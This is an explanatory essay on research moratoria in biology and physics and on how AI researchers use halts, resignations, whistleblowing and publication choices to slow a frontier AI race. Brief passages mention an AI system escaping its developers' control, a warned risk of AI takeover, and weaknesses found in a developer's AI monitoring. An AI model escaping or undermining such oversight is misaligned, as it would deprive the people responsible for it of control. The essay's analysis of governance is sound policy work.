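
Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*, the term became common in policy debates in 2011 because of two NIH-funded projects on H5N1 bird flu. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each produced a virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do.

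In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days. Other research on H5N1 continued. Sixty days was too short to settle the dispute, so they extended the pause until January 2013. They then declared it over for countries that had decided how to oversee the work, while researchers with American funding waited for new federal rules. Again, nobody appears to have broken the agreement. Supporters considered the experiments useful for spotting dangerous strains in nature, and the pause delayed them by about a year.

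The pause gave governments time to write rules, but it didn't resolve whether the experiments were worth the risk. The US government stopped funding some of them from 2014 to 2017. In July 2026 it went further with the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which prohibits federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. Wain-Hobson welcomes the prohibition in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) and reads it as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. Infection Control Today reported in *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) that other specialists fear it will leave the country less prepared for the next outbreak.

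### Mirror-image bacteria, since December 2024

Many of life's molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things use almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such an organism and that few viruses or predators could keep it in check. According to Chemistry World's *Pause work on ‘mirror life’, recommends panel of international experts*, they recommended that nobody create one without compelling evidence that it would be safe. They supported continued work on individual mirror molecules, some of which make good drugs.

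Some of the scientists gave up their own goals. The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn* reported that Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped once she understood the risks. Most researchers have had to give up much less. The group estimated that a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that mirror bacteria appear to offer little benefit, whereas nuclear weapons gave countries a strategic advantage.

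Not everyone accepts the warning in full. Ting Zhu, who studies mirror-image molecules in Hangzhou, supports caution but doubts anyone could build a complete mirror bacterium in the foreseeable future. One critic told the immunologists' association AAI (2025) that the authors had neglected the immune system's capacity to respond and the many drugs that might work.

Support for a halt has grown since then. Participants at the 2025 Spirit of Asilomar biotechnology conference signed a statement against creating mirror life. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* quotes a biosecurity expert who was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not imposed one immediately. The American policy of July 2026 counts the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, but it doesn't cover privately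 funded work or most purely computational research.

No binding global ban on creating mirror life existed when scientists met in Singapore in late September 2026 to discuss how to govern the field. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* explains that researchers also disagree about how early on the path to a mirror bacterium they should stop. Earlier in 2026, for example, researchers at Adamala's university reported a synthetic cell that could copy its genome and divide for a few generations. It was not a mirror cell, but the skills involved would help someone build one. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned in March that falling costs could let more people try, according to BBC Science Focus. The agreement has not had a real test, because nobody can make a mirror bacterium yet.

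### Heritable genome editing, and the researcher who went ahead

Heritable, or germline, editing changes the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm, so that children and their descendants inherit the change. The CRISPR technique made such edits far easier. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to produce children this way until researchers had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed. In November 2018, as the second summit was about to open in Hong Kong, its organisers learned that one of their invited speakers, He Jiankui of Shenzhen, had edited a gene linked to HIV infection in embryos that became twin girls.

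Baltimore, who chaired the Hong Kong summit and signed Berg's letter in 1974, publicly called this "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community". He and his fellow organiser Lovell-Badge write in *The Value and Limits of Statements from the Scientific Community* that they know of no further attempts, but they are reluctant to credit their summits. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison in 2019, which probably deterred others more than another statement would have.

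The line was also less clear than it looks in hindsight. Scientists published three prominent statements within about a month in early 2015, and the Center for Genetics and Society's *Calling for "More than a Moratorium" on Human Germline Modification* noted that they proposed different kinds of moratorium. But the 2015 summit statement plainly covered what He did, so confusion doesn't explain his decision. The statement failed because one person with modest equipment could ignore it and nobody was in a position to notice.

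### Conditions for a working moratorium

Five conditions help explain why some of these efforts held. The ratings below are rough. Several conditions tend to occur together, and there are too few cases to tell which matters most.

| Case | Few able groups | Sharp line | Someone able to enforce it | Little profit at stake | Agreed way to resume | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Failed within weeks |
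| Fission, 1940 | Yes, within one country | Yes, by case review | Yes, journal editors | No, but war outweighed it | Partly | Held in the United States |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Yes | Yes | Yes, the NIH | Mostly | Yes | Held until rules replaced it |
| Bird flu, 2012 | Yes | Mostly | Yes, mainly the NIH | Yes | Partly | Held for a year |
| Mirror bacteria, since 2024 | Yes | Only at the final step | Partly | Yes | Partly | No known breach |
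| Heritable editing, since 2015 | No | Yes, for births | No | Partly | Vague | One researcher broke it |
| Frontier AI training, 2026 | Yes, for now | Partly | No | No | No | No moratorium exists |

**Few able groups.** AI mostly meets this condition, since only about a dozen American and Chinese companies are at or near the frontier. If only the American companies halted, they could fall behind once the halt outlasted their lead of about seven months, though they could stop for somewhat longer if Chinese developers depend heavily on copying their models. The number of able groups may also grow as it becomes cheaper to reach a given level of capability, which the UN's advisers fear will happen with mirror life too.

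Companies could draw a sharp line by agreeing not to train any model with more than a certain amount of computation. Lawmakers in California and the European Union already use such thresholds. This limit would be easier to check than a promise to be careful, but it would miss much of what now drives progress if METR's reviewers are right that Anthropic's recent acceleration came mostly from AI and not from extra training compute. A moratorium that covered AI systems improving other AI systems would address the danger more directly, but nobody has clearly separated such work from an ordinary programmer's use of a coding assistant. Researchers on mirror life face a similar problem, since useful work and dangerous work share most of their early steps.

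**Funders and journals could enforce the 1974 moratorium.** Many of the scientists involved depended on the NIH for money, and all of them depended on journals for recognition. Anyone who ran a forbidden experiment would have struggled to publish it and might have lost their next grant. Frontier AI has no equivalent. Investors fund developers because they expect them to keep building, and a developer can profit from a model without publishing anything about it. Chip makers and cloud companies could refuse to supply a company that broke an agreement, but they profit from the race, and Nvidia's chief executive has declined to support even pacing. Biology has the same gap on a smaller scale. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) found that federal biosafety policy generally didn't cover privately funded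 research, apart from rules on listed agents and toxins.

**Little profit at stake.** AI is far from meeting this condition, because the leading developers earn so much and have committed to buy so much computing power. In 1939 even the prospect of funding for nuclear power helped persuade Joliot-Curie to publish. A company that agreed to stop would still have to pay for much of its hardware and would lose the income it had planned to pay with.

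The leading AI companies have no agreed way to resume after a pause. OpenAI alone decided when to restart its training in October 2026. Amodei has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days, but a fixed period can end before the main question is settled, as the flu researchers' 60-day pause did in 2012. Berg and his colleagues handled this better by asking for a meeting and for guidelines, so everyone knew who would decide what came next. AI researchers could write a test for resuming before anybody agrees to stop, and they would not need their employers' permission to start drafting it.

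### Does Asilomar carry over to AI?

People who want AI researchers to hold back often cite Asilomar. A group of them met at the same conference centre in 2017 to write the Asilomar AI Principles. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In 1974 biologists saw a serious but unproven danger and stopped some of their work before anyone was hurt.
2. The halt held because scientists persuaded one another, not because a law forced them.
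3. It was temporary, and it led to rules that let research continue at an acceptable cost.
4. AI researchers today are in a similar enough position that a halt could work for them too.

The history supports the claim that biologists acted early. It only partly supports the claim about persuasion, because the scientists knew that the NIH controlled much of their funding and that politicians might intervene if they did nothing. Biology flourished under the rules, and most of the delays were short. A delay in AI might postpone larger benefits, but it might also prevent more harm.

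The claim that AI research today resembles molecular biology in 1974 is the hardest to defend. Molecular biologists competed for discoveries and prizes, but no company's survival depended on their next experiment. Berg could bring together many of the leading figures, who could decide for their own laboratories. A researcher at an AI company can't decide for her employer in the same way. No leading developer stopped training after a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause.

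Defenders of the comparison reply that commercial interest in gene splicing arose almost at once. Two signers of Berg's letter, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had invented a basic method for splicing genes, and Stanford applied for a patent on it in November 1974, while the moratorium was in force. In 1976 Boyer co-founded Genentech, which announced two years later that bacteria could make human insulin. The NIH guidelines didn't bind private companies, but companies generally followed them, even though the new industry had a great deal of money to make.

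Competition did make the NIH's rules harder to uphold. In 1977 a university team in San Francisco, racing others to clone the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. The NIH also loosened its rules as the industry grew, though evidence that the work was safer than feared gave it a good reason to do so.

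The reply shows that safety rules can survive the arrival of commerce, but not that researchers can introduce a halt once companies depend on the work, because in biology the halt came first. The comparison therefore applies best to AI work that no developer yet does or sells. Letting a system build its successor without human help may be an example. A halt there would still be harder than the one on recombinant DNA in 1974, because several companies are openly working towards it and expect to profit. Baltimore and Lovell-Badge draw a more modest lesson. They recommend that scientific leaders propose guiding principles for the use of AI in research, and they accept that stricter governance may be necessary.

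### Who defined the danger at Asilomar?

Asilomar's organisers concentrated on laboratory accidents and set aside biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people. They invited some lawyers and journalists, but the participants were overwhelmingly scientists, many of whom wanted to resume the work they were judging. Scholars of science policy such as Sheila Jasanoff and Benjamin Hurlbut have long criticised the meeting for this, arguing that the scientists turned a question about what kind of research a society should allow into a technical question that only they could answer.

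The narrow agenda helped, because the participants had three days to agree on laboratory safety and could hardly have settled the future of human genetics as well. But leaving out the public caused problems. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, alarmed by plans for a new laboratory at Harvard, imposed its own temporary halt on the riskier experiments. It appointed a panel of residents, who questioned scientists for months and then recommended letting the work go ahead with a few extra safeguards. The residents had understood the issue well enough to make a reasonable decision, and the research had more local support afterwards.

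The organisers of the 2015 genome-editing summit seem to have learned from the criticism, since they made broad agreement in society a condition for going ahead. They didn't explain how to tell when society had agreed, so their halt had no clear end. AI researchers who propose a moratorium face the same choice. If they define the danger as an AI system that escapes its developers' control, they can write fairly precise tests for when to resume. But people who worry more about losing their jobs, or about a few companies gaining too much power, would have no reason to consider those tests enough.

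## Refusing, resigning and speaking out

A moratorium needs many laboratories to agree, but a researcher can refuse a task, resign or talk to a journalist on her own. What this achieves depends on how badly her employer needs her and how many people trust what she says. In 2019 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, advised AI researchers to "vote with their feet". He argued that researchers had a lot of power because companies were competing for too few of them.

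### Where the power comes from

In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) tried to explain why AI researchers had won several disputes with companies and governments since 2013. He analysed them first as experts, who form what political scientists call an epistemic community, a network of specialists who share beliefs about how their subject works, what counts as good evidence and what policy should follow. Nuclear scientists and strategists played this role in the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. He also analysed AI researchers as workers, who have bargaining power because they can hurt an employer that disagrees with them while suffering little harm themselves.

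A researcher who resigns gives up her bargaining power but keeps her expertise, at least for a while. Her knowledge of a frontier developer's plans may be out of date within months.

Belfield took five conditions for each kind of power from earlier scholarship and judged how well AI researchers met them. The last column below gives rough grades for his forecasts, based on events up to late 2026.

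| Condition | Belfield's view in 2020 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *As experts* | | |
| The issue is uncertain and prominent | Yes, though the novelty would fade | Public interest grew instead |
| They have access to decision-makers | Yes, and this would last | Right for company leaders, less clear for staff |
| Good data exist, and their aims fit existing institutions | Yes, and the data would improve | Partly right, but companies hold most of the data |
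| Policy is at an early or technical stage | Yes, but the terms of debate would harden | Right, since the first laws are in force |
| They are credible and more united than their opponents | Yes, but this might not last | They agree more on the danger than on the remedy |
| *As workers* | | |
| The product needs constant work and depends on public goodwill | Yes, and this would last | Mixed, since Anthropic sells mostly to businesses |
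| The rules of bargaining favour them | No, because of weak unions and secrecy agreements | Slightly better |
| Employers can't easily replace them | Yes, with at most small changes | Weakening as AI does more of the research |
| Demand for them exceeds supply | Yes, but the future was unclear | Still true of the best researchers |
| They are willing to act together | Fairly, but this might not last | Many sign petitions and few resign |

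Belfield left open whether the supply of researchers would catch up with demand and whether researchers would stay united. Demand kept up, and in 2018 specialists with little industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock. In 2025 Altman claimed that Meta was offering some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Unity has been harder to maintain, and Belfield was right to warn that people who wanted to work with the military might become the more united side.

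He expected replacement workers to come from universities, where a doctorate in machine learning takes four to six years. His main omission was the possibility that AI might do part of the job.

### Exit, voice and the disputes of 2018

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organisation that is going wrong. Exit means leaving, and voice means trying to change the organisation by complaining. Managers listen more carefully to someone who might leave. But if leaving is easy, the people who care most tend to leave first, and the organisation loses its best critics.

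In April 2018, 50 researchers who didn't work at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) pledged to stop all collaboration with it, because they feared that one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with Hanwha Systems, a South Korean arms company. KAIST soon declared that it would not work on such weapons. The boycott required little sacrifice from the signatories and threatened KAIST's standing abroad, and KAIST could end it by issuing a statement. The signatories had few ways of checking what the centre did afterwards.

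Google's employees had a harder task, because their employer had a contract to lose. In March 2018 they learned that Google was working on Project Maven, in which the US Department of Defense used AI to analyse drone footage. About 3,000 of them signed a letter against it, and roughly a dozen resigned. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. In October it withdrew from bidding for a large military cloud contract. In Belfield's account, managers and officials seem to have thought that only they had to agree, and then found that they needed the employees' agreement too.

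The employees' victory was partial. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir. In August 2018 news broke of Dragonfly, a censored search engine that Google was secretly building for China, and employees had to organise again. Two of them complained that fighting one project after another was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons from its principles. In the announcement, which he co-wrote, Hassabis cited global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. The employees who protested in 2018 had won a decision and a written principle, but no say over whether Google could reverse them. The pledge their protest won still lasted more than six years, longer than most of the scientific moratoria.

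### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign and believed that he was giving up most of his family's wealth.

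Belfield pointed out in 2020 that non-disclosure agreements kept technology workers quiet even after they left. OpenAI's terms were harsher because they covered opinions as well as secrets. After the terms were reported, Altman said that the clause on vested shares embarrassed him and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. Facing bad publicity and employees who were just learning what they would have to sign, the company dropped the clause and released most former employees from their promise to stay quiet.

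In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously. They asked frontier developers to accept four principles:

1. Companies will not use contracts to stop criticism about risks, or punish critics by withholding money they have earned.
2. Companies will provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
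3. Companies will let staff raise concerns in public too, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Companies will not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

Companies have the most reason to resist the principle on confidential information, because without it they can block many warnings by classifying the evidence as secret. But the principle would let each employee judge when the other channels had failed, and a careless employee could publish details that help a rival or an attacker. To limit this risk, the letter concedes that staff should first use an adequate internal process, once one exists.

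### Two departures from Anthropic

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He had been in the industry for about three years, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

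Coxon's argument was more careful than that phrase. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that he thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure it was under, but did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, a Turkish report that translates his posts at length, adds that he was optimistic about agreements between American companies to limit their pace. He thought incidents like the Hugging Face break-in had made such agreements easier to reach, and he asked researchers at the companies to use the moment to demand different conditions.

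Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was right. He personally estimated the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Employees who criticise their company usually have to choose between softening their words and leaving, but Hubinger did neither.

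Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier, and Coxon's posts prompted him to explain why sooner than he had planned. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier developer to spend too little on safety. He thinks Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's partly by luck. He also thinks even holding progress at its current pace could be a win. But he argues that companies that agreed to hold back together would risk antitrust claims, and that politicians will not act while only the companies can see what is happening. He therefore took a job at METR to show that independent checks are possible.

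Benton wants companies to disclose how fast their models are improving, report near-misses as well as accidents, and let outsiders check their safety plans against a minimum standard. Events that week supported the case for better reporting. Rai (2026) notes in *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* that the last of Anthropic's four incidents to come to light did so on 9 September, eight months after it happened.

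It is hard to tell what the departures changed. Amodei published his first essay on pacing four days after Coxon's posts. But Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek account of Coxon's interview with the Wall Street Journal, says Anthropic's leaders had already called on the industry to slow down. By October, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) was describing elite researchers as leading a rebellion at their companies. Many employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition during the year.

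Investors bought Anthropic's shares anyway, and the company was worth $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market in November, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). Coxon spent part of that day outside its headquarters, where protesters were calling for a ban on models that build their own successors. He said that only political action would slow the companies down.

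He is not sure he was right to leave. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* quotes him as saying he might have had more impact by staying and doing safety research. That would have meant changing jobs within the company, since he worked on making models more capable.

### "If I leave, someone less careful takes my place"

Benton writes that many safety researchers feel trapped. If they stay, they may take part in enormous harm, and if they stop, less conscientious people will take over. The case for staying can be set out in steps:

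1. If I leave, the company will soon fill my job.
2. My replacement will be less careful than I am.
3. How careful I am affects what the company does.
4. Leaving would do little good in other ways.
5. So I should stay.

Some jobs are harder for a company to fill than others. In 2020 Belfield considered skilled AI workers hard to replace, and leading researchers still are. When a company finds a replacement, that person often comes from another post in the same small field, so the field still loses some capacity. Resignations have no effect on the race only if new people enter the field as fast as others leave.

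The replacement may also be just as careful. A vacancy on a safety team mostly attracts people who care about safety, so whoever took Benton's place may share his worries and lack only his experience. The fear of a less careful replacement is more realistic if many careful people leave at once, because the company would then have to recruit people who don't share their concerns. Even then, a researcher's staying matters only to the extent that she does better than her replacement would. If she catches ten serious faults a year and her replacement would catch eight, her staying means two more are caught each year.

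The claim about influence fits badly with the claim that the company can easily fill the job, because a company that can easily replace a researcher has little reason to listen to her. In the launch-week example, the researcher found the fault and the company launched anyway. A defender could reply that careful people make many small decisions that managers never see, such as which test to run or how plainly to describe a failure. That is a good reason for a safety researcher to stay, but a much weaker one for a pretraining researcher, because her care goes into a job whose main effect is to speed up the race.

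A resignation can also inform the public, make the complaints of those who stay more credible, or give an independent evaluator a recruit who knows a frontier developer from the inside. According to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, Coxon accepted that his departure would not slow the race by itself and presented it as adding one more voice from within. Each further resignation will probably attract less attention, unless people start to leave in groups.

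Some people would reject the conclusion even if they accepted every premise. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who could take a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the work more zealously. Williams objected to moral theories that judge the choice only by its outcomes, because they give no special weight to George's convictions or to the fact that he would be the one doing the work. An AI researcher can refuse for the same kind of reason, but the more lives she thinks depend on the outcome, the harder it is for her to put her integrity first.

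Companies use the same argument about themselves. *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reports Coxon's view that Anthropic races because it believes it is the only responsible developer. At most one company can be the most careful, but people at several may find the argument persuasive, and then none of them stops racing. Coxon answered that anyone who joins the race for this reason needs extraordinary confidence that no better course is available.

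### Can recruits change rival companies?

Amodei claims that researchers can influence rival companies by choosing where to work. He writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. Once a few candidates have done so, he says, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Candidates lose almost nothing by doing this, since they were going to refuse the other offers anyway, and they speak up when employers want them most.

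Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, according to Reporter.gr. He then worked on pretraining, so that reputation also helped Anthropic build more capable models. He found the company's efforts sincere but still concluded that no company could develop such AI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

Amodei offers no data for his claim, and he benefits if people believe it, because it makes a job at Anthropic look like a way to improve the whole industry. A company can also be "much more interested" in a practice without adopting it. Rivals may also adopt a practice for reasons unrelated to recruiting, such as an accident that frightened them or a law they expect to require it.

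Good evidence would start with a list of the dates when Anthropic introduced each practice and when rivals followed. The rivals' recruiters could supply the reasons that candidates gave for refusing offers. If Amodei is right, companies should have copied the practices after the refusals began, and they should have copied those that candidates mentioned sooner than equally easy ones that candidates never heard about. Practices that are hard to adopt would be the most informative, since a company may readily publish another safety document and still refuse to delay a launch. It would also help to know whether Anthropic loses recruits when it drops a practice they say they value.

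### What the law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or responsible people within the company, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. This roughly means a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give employees who use it monthly updates.

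The act gives employees much less than the "Right to Warn" letter requested. It covers only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and it doesn't protect statements to journalists or the public. The researcher in the launch-week example would probably qualify if she went to the attorney general, because she works on safety and can point to a particular fault that might cause $50 billion of damage. Coxon probably would not have qualified, because he worked on pretraining, posted on X and warned about the direction of the whole industry.

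California's general whistleblower law covers more employees, but it protects reports of suspected law-breaking, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal. The state helps them more by refusing to enforce most noncompete agreements. A researcher who dislikes her employer's conduct can therefore join a rival without a long wait, which strengthens any threat to leave.

Federal securities law protects some whistleblowers. Anthropic is now a listed company, so the Sarbanes–Oxley Act protects its employees if they report suspected fraud against shareholders. An employee could rely on this if Anthropic misled investors about a model's safety, but not if it described a dangerous model honestly. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. It covered contractors as well as employees, and protected those who reported a company's failure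 to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if the company had broken no law.

Protection from retaliation does little for someone who resigns in protest. She usually forfeits her unvested shares because she left, whatever her reasons.

### Pay, shares and automated research

Belfield counted high pay as a strength, because well-paid workers can afford to leave. Shares, however, make leaving more expensive. NDTV reports that Anthropic's employees must stay for six months before any shares vest and that Coxon left after four, though The Standard says only that his shares had not fully vested. He kept his OpenAI shares. At Stanford in November he agreed that they were "blood money" and explained that he liked money. A few days later, after much ridicule, he promised to donate their full value to AI safety organisations. Thousands of people who still work at these companies have a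 similar conflict of interest but rarely have to defend it in public.

A stock-market listing could weaken this tie, since employees who can sell their shares no longer need the company to do well. Some will be rich enough to resign without another job. But Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that Anthropic's charitable plans, including a scheme that matches employees' donations at up to three to one, also depend on its share price. An employee who plans to give her money to safety research therefore still has a reason not to say anything that would lower the price.

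Automated AI research may do more to weaken researchers' position. In 2020, researchers had power partly because a company could not carry on with only a few of them. It could if AI agents wrote most of the code and ran most of the experiments. For now, automation may instead strengthen the position of a few people. If the Anthropic employees who reported large productivity gains are even partly right, the company would lose far more than before when one of them left. That would give it strong reason to listen to the people who direct the agents, but less reason to listen to other staff.

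Safety researchers may be harder to automate than their colleagues. In *AI #194*, thezvi mentions that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. But being hard to replace gives researchers power only to the extent that their employer needs their work. A company can train its next model with an understaffed safety team, but not without the people or agents who do the training.

How long researchers can bargain depends on how fast their work is automated. After METR published its findings on Anthropic, Christiano spoke of a material risk of an AI takeover within six to 12 months, while thezvi thinks many people have moved their forecasts too far. In November 2018, 20,000 Google employees and contractors stopped work for a day over sexual harassment, which helped end the company's practice of forcing full-time staff to take disputes to private arbitration. A similar stoppage over safety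 would disrupt a frontier developer most while it still relies on people to build its models, but that is also when the danger is hardest to prove to colleagues whose shares are at stake.

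## Publishing, delaying and withholding research

Most AI researchers decide several times a year what to publish, while few will resign or join a strike. What they publish affects how quickly rivals catch up and how much outsiders can learn about the dangers of a company's models. Nuclear physicists faced a similar choice in 1939, but they mainly had results to publish or withhold, whereas an AI project produces several things that a researcher can release separately.

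### What researchers can release, and how they can hold back

An AI research project may produce an idea, such as a new way to train a model, and code that puts the idea into practice. It may also produce weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. A project may also produce findings about risk, such as evidence that a model deceives its users.

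*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) considers who gains from published ideas, code and weights. A strong idea helps skilled groups that could not quite have found it alone. Code helps less skilled groups, because experts can write their own from the paper. Weights help groups that can't pay for the training. The paper is about misuse, but much the same is true of competition.

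| Item | Who gains most | Likely effect on the race |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Well-funded developers that had not found it | Narrows leads and may add competitors |
| Code | Smaller companies and universities | Adds competitors behind the frontier |
| Weights | Anyone who can't afford the training | Takes customers from closed developers |
| Finding about risk | Everyone who builds, uses or regulates similar models | Little, unless explaining the danger reveals a method |

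OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, solved problems through long chains of reasoning, and OpenAI did not publish its training method. Four months later DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, with its weights and a paper on its training method. Withholding the o1 method had delayed a capable rival by only a few months. Once DeepSeek's method was public, small university teams reproduced parts of it within weeks.

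A researcher can withhold work entirely, or announce a result without the materials needed to reproduce it. Even the announcement alone helps rivals, because they learn that the result is achievable.

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and civil society groups, suggests several ways to stage a release. Researchers could release a weaker version first, wait until safeguards are ready, or announce a release date in advance. They could also wait for an event, such as another group coming close to publishing the same work, or set a date to reconsider.

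With structured access, outsiders can use or study a model but can't take a copy. OpenAI has sold access to GPT-3 and most later models this way since 2020. The weights stay on OpenAI's servers, so the company can cut off an abusive customer or repair a fault for everyone at once. But rivals can copy some of a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, which is called distillation.

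### The case for restraint

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who also worked on the 2013 race model, set out the main argument that publishing worsens a race. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. If all developers have the same algorithms and code, they differ mainly in computing power and data.
2. Publication therefore brings more developers close to the frontier and shortens the leader's lead.
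3. A leader with a short lead can't stop to finish its safety work, or accept a slower but safer system, without falling behind.
4. The more developers there are near the frontier, the likelier it is that one of them will go ahead without safeguards, and the harder it is for all of them to agree.
5. Publishing capability methods therefore raises the risk of disaster when AI becomes very powerful.

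Bostrom imagines a safety mechanism that takes six months to build and test after the rest of a system is ready. A developer with a three-month lead would fall to second place halfway through this work. He also expects general openness to speed up capabilities research more than safety research, because researchers already share much of their safety work. He considers this effect modest compared with the effect of openness on developers' leads.

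The claim that more competitors enter when everyone has the same knowledge is weaker now than in 2017. A frontier developer needs computing power worth many billions of dollars, so publishing an idea would create few new frontier rivals. It could still help the second-placed company catch the leader.

Secrecy has also done less to preserve leads than the argument for it implies. Leads have been short since 2024, even though the leading companies have published much less about their best models. Employees change jobs, rivals study each other's products, and several groups often have the same idea. Leads might have been shorter if the companies had published everything, so restraint probably still helps, but not enough to give any company a comfortable lead of six months.

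The argument also depends on the leader using its lead for safety. In the 2013 model, when rivals can see how far ahead the leader is, the leader takes as many precautions as its lead allows. A real company might instead use that lead to win customers or start training its next model sooner.

### The case for openness

Bostrom also gives the arguments on the other side. Put together, they run like this:

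1. Developers deceive themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its capability, because they get clearer feedback about capability.
2. Outsiders can correct this bias, and they have less to gain from an early launch.
3. Outsiders can help only if they have detailed information about the system.
4. Companies that expect to share in a rival's success have less reason to rush.
5. Openness therefore helps safety more than it helps capability.

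The claim about self-deception fits OpenAI's experience in 2026, when outside reviewers found weaknesses in its monitoring that its own staff had missed or not fixed. But those reviewers worked inside the company under an agreement, and their review didn't require OpenAI to publish its training methods. The need for outside scrutiny is therefore a good reason for structured access and for publishing safety findings, but a much weaker one for publishing capability methods.

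Sharing can reduce the pressure to rush only if rivals believe it will last. Bostrom points out that a developer could publish freely while AI is weak and stop when it becomes dangerous, which would avoid most of the damage that sharing does to developers' leads. But a developer that keeps this option open hasn't really promised to share anything. Several of OpenAI's founders presented openness as a reason for creating the company in 2015, but within five years it had stopped releasing the weights of its best models.

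Elon Musk, one of those founders, argued that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group would have all the power. Bostrom agrees that openness makes a monopoly less likely and sees this as a benefit. But he doubts that openness would keep AI under control, because systems built from the same published code might share the same flaw.

His conclusions depend on what a developer publishes. He calls openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided it doesn't reveal too much about other things. He generally welcomes openness about a project's goals and governance, which can build trust. He thinks openness about capabilities helps society prepare but may intensify the race.

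### Does publication help attackers or defenders?

Besides racing, the risk of misuse is another reason to withhold research. Shevlane and Dafoe studied whether publication gives more help to people who want to misuse a technology or to those trying to prevent misuse. The help to attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that publication helps attackers most when they are in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, where they can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves.

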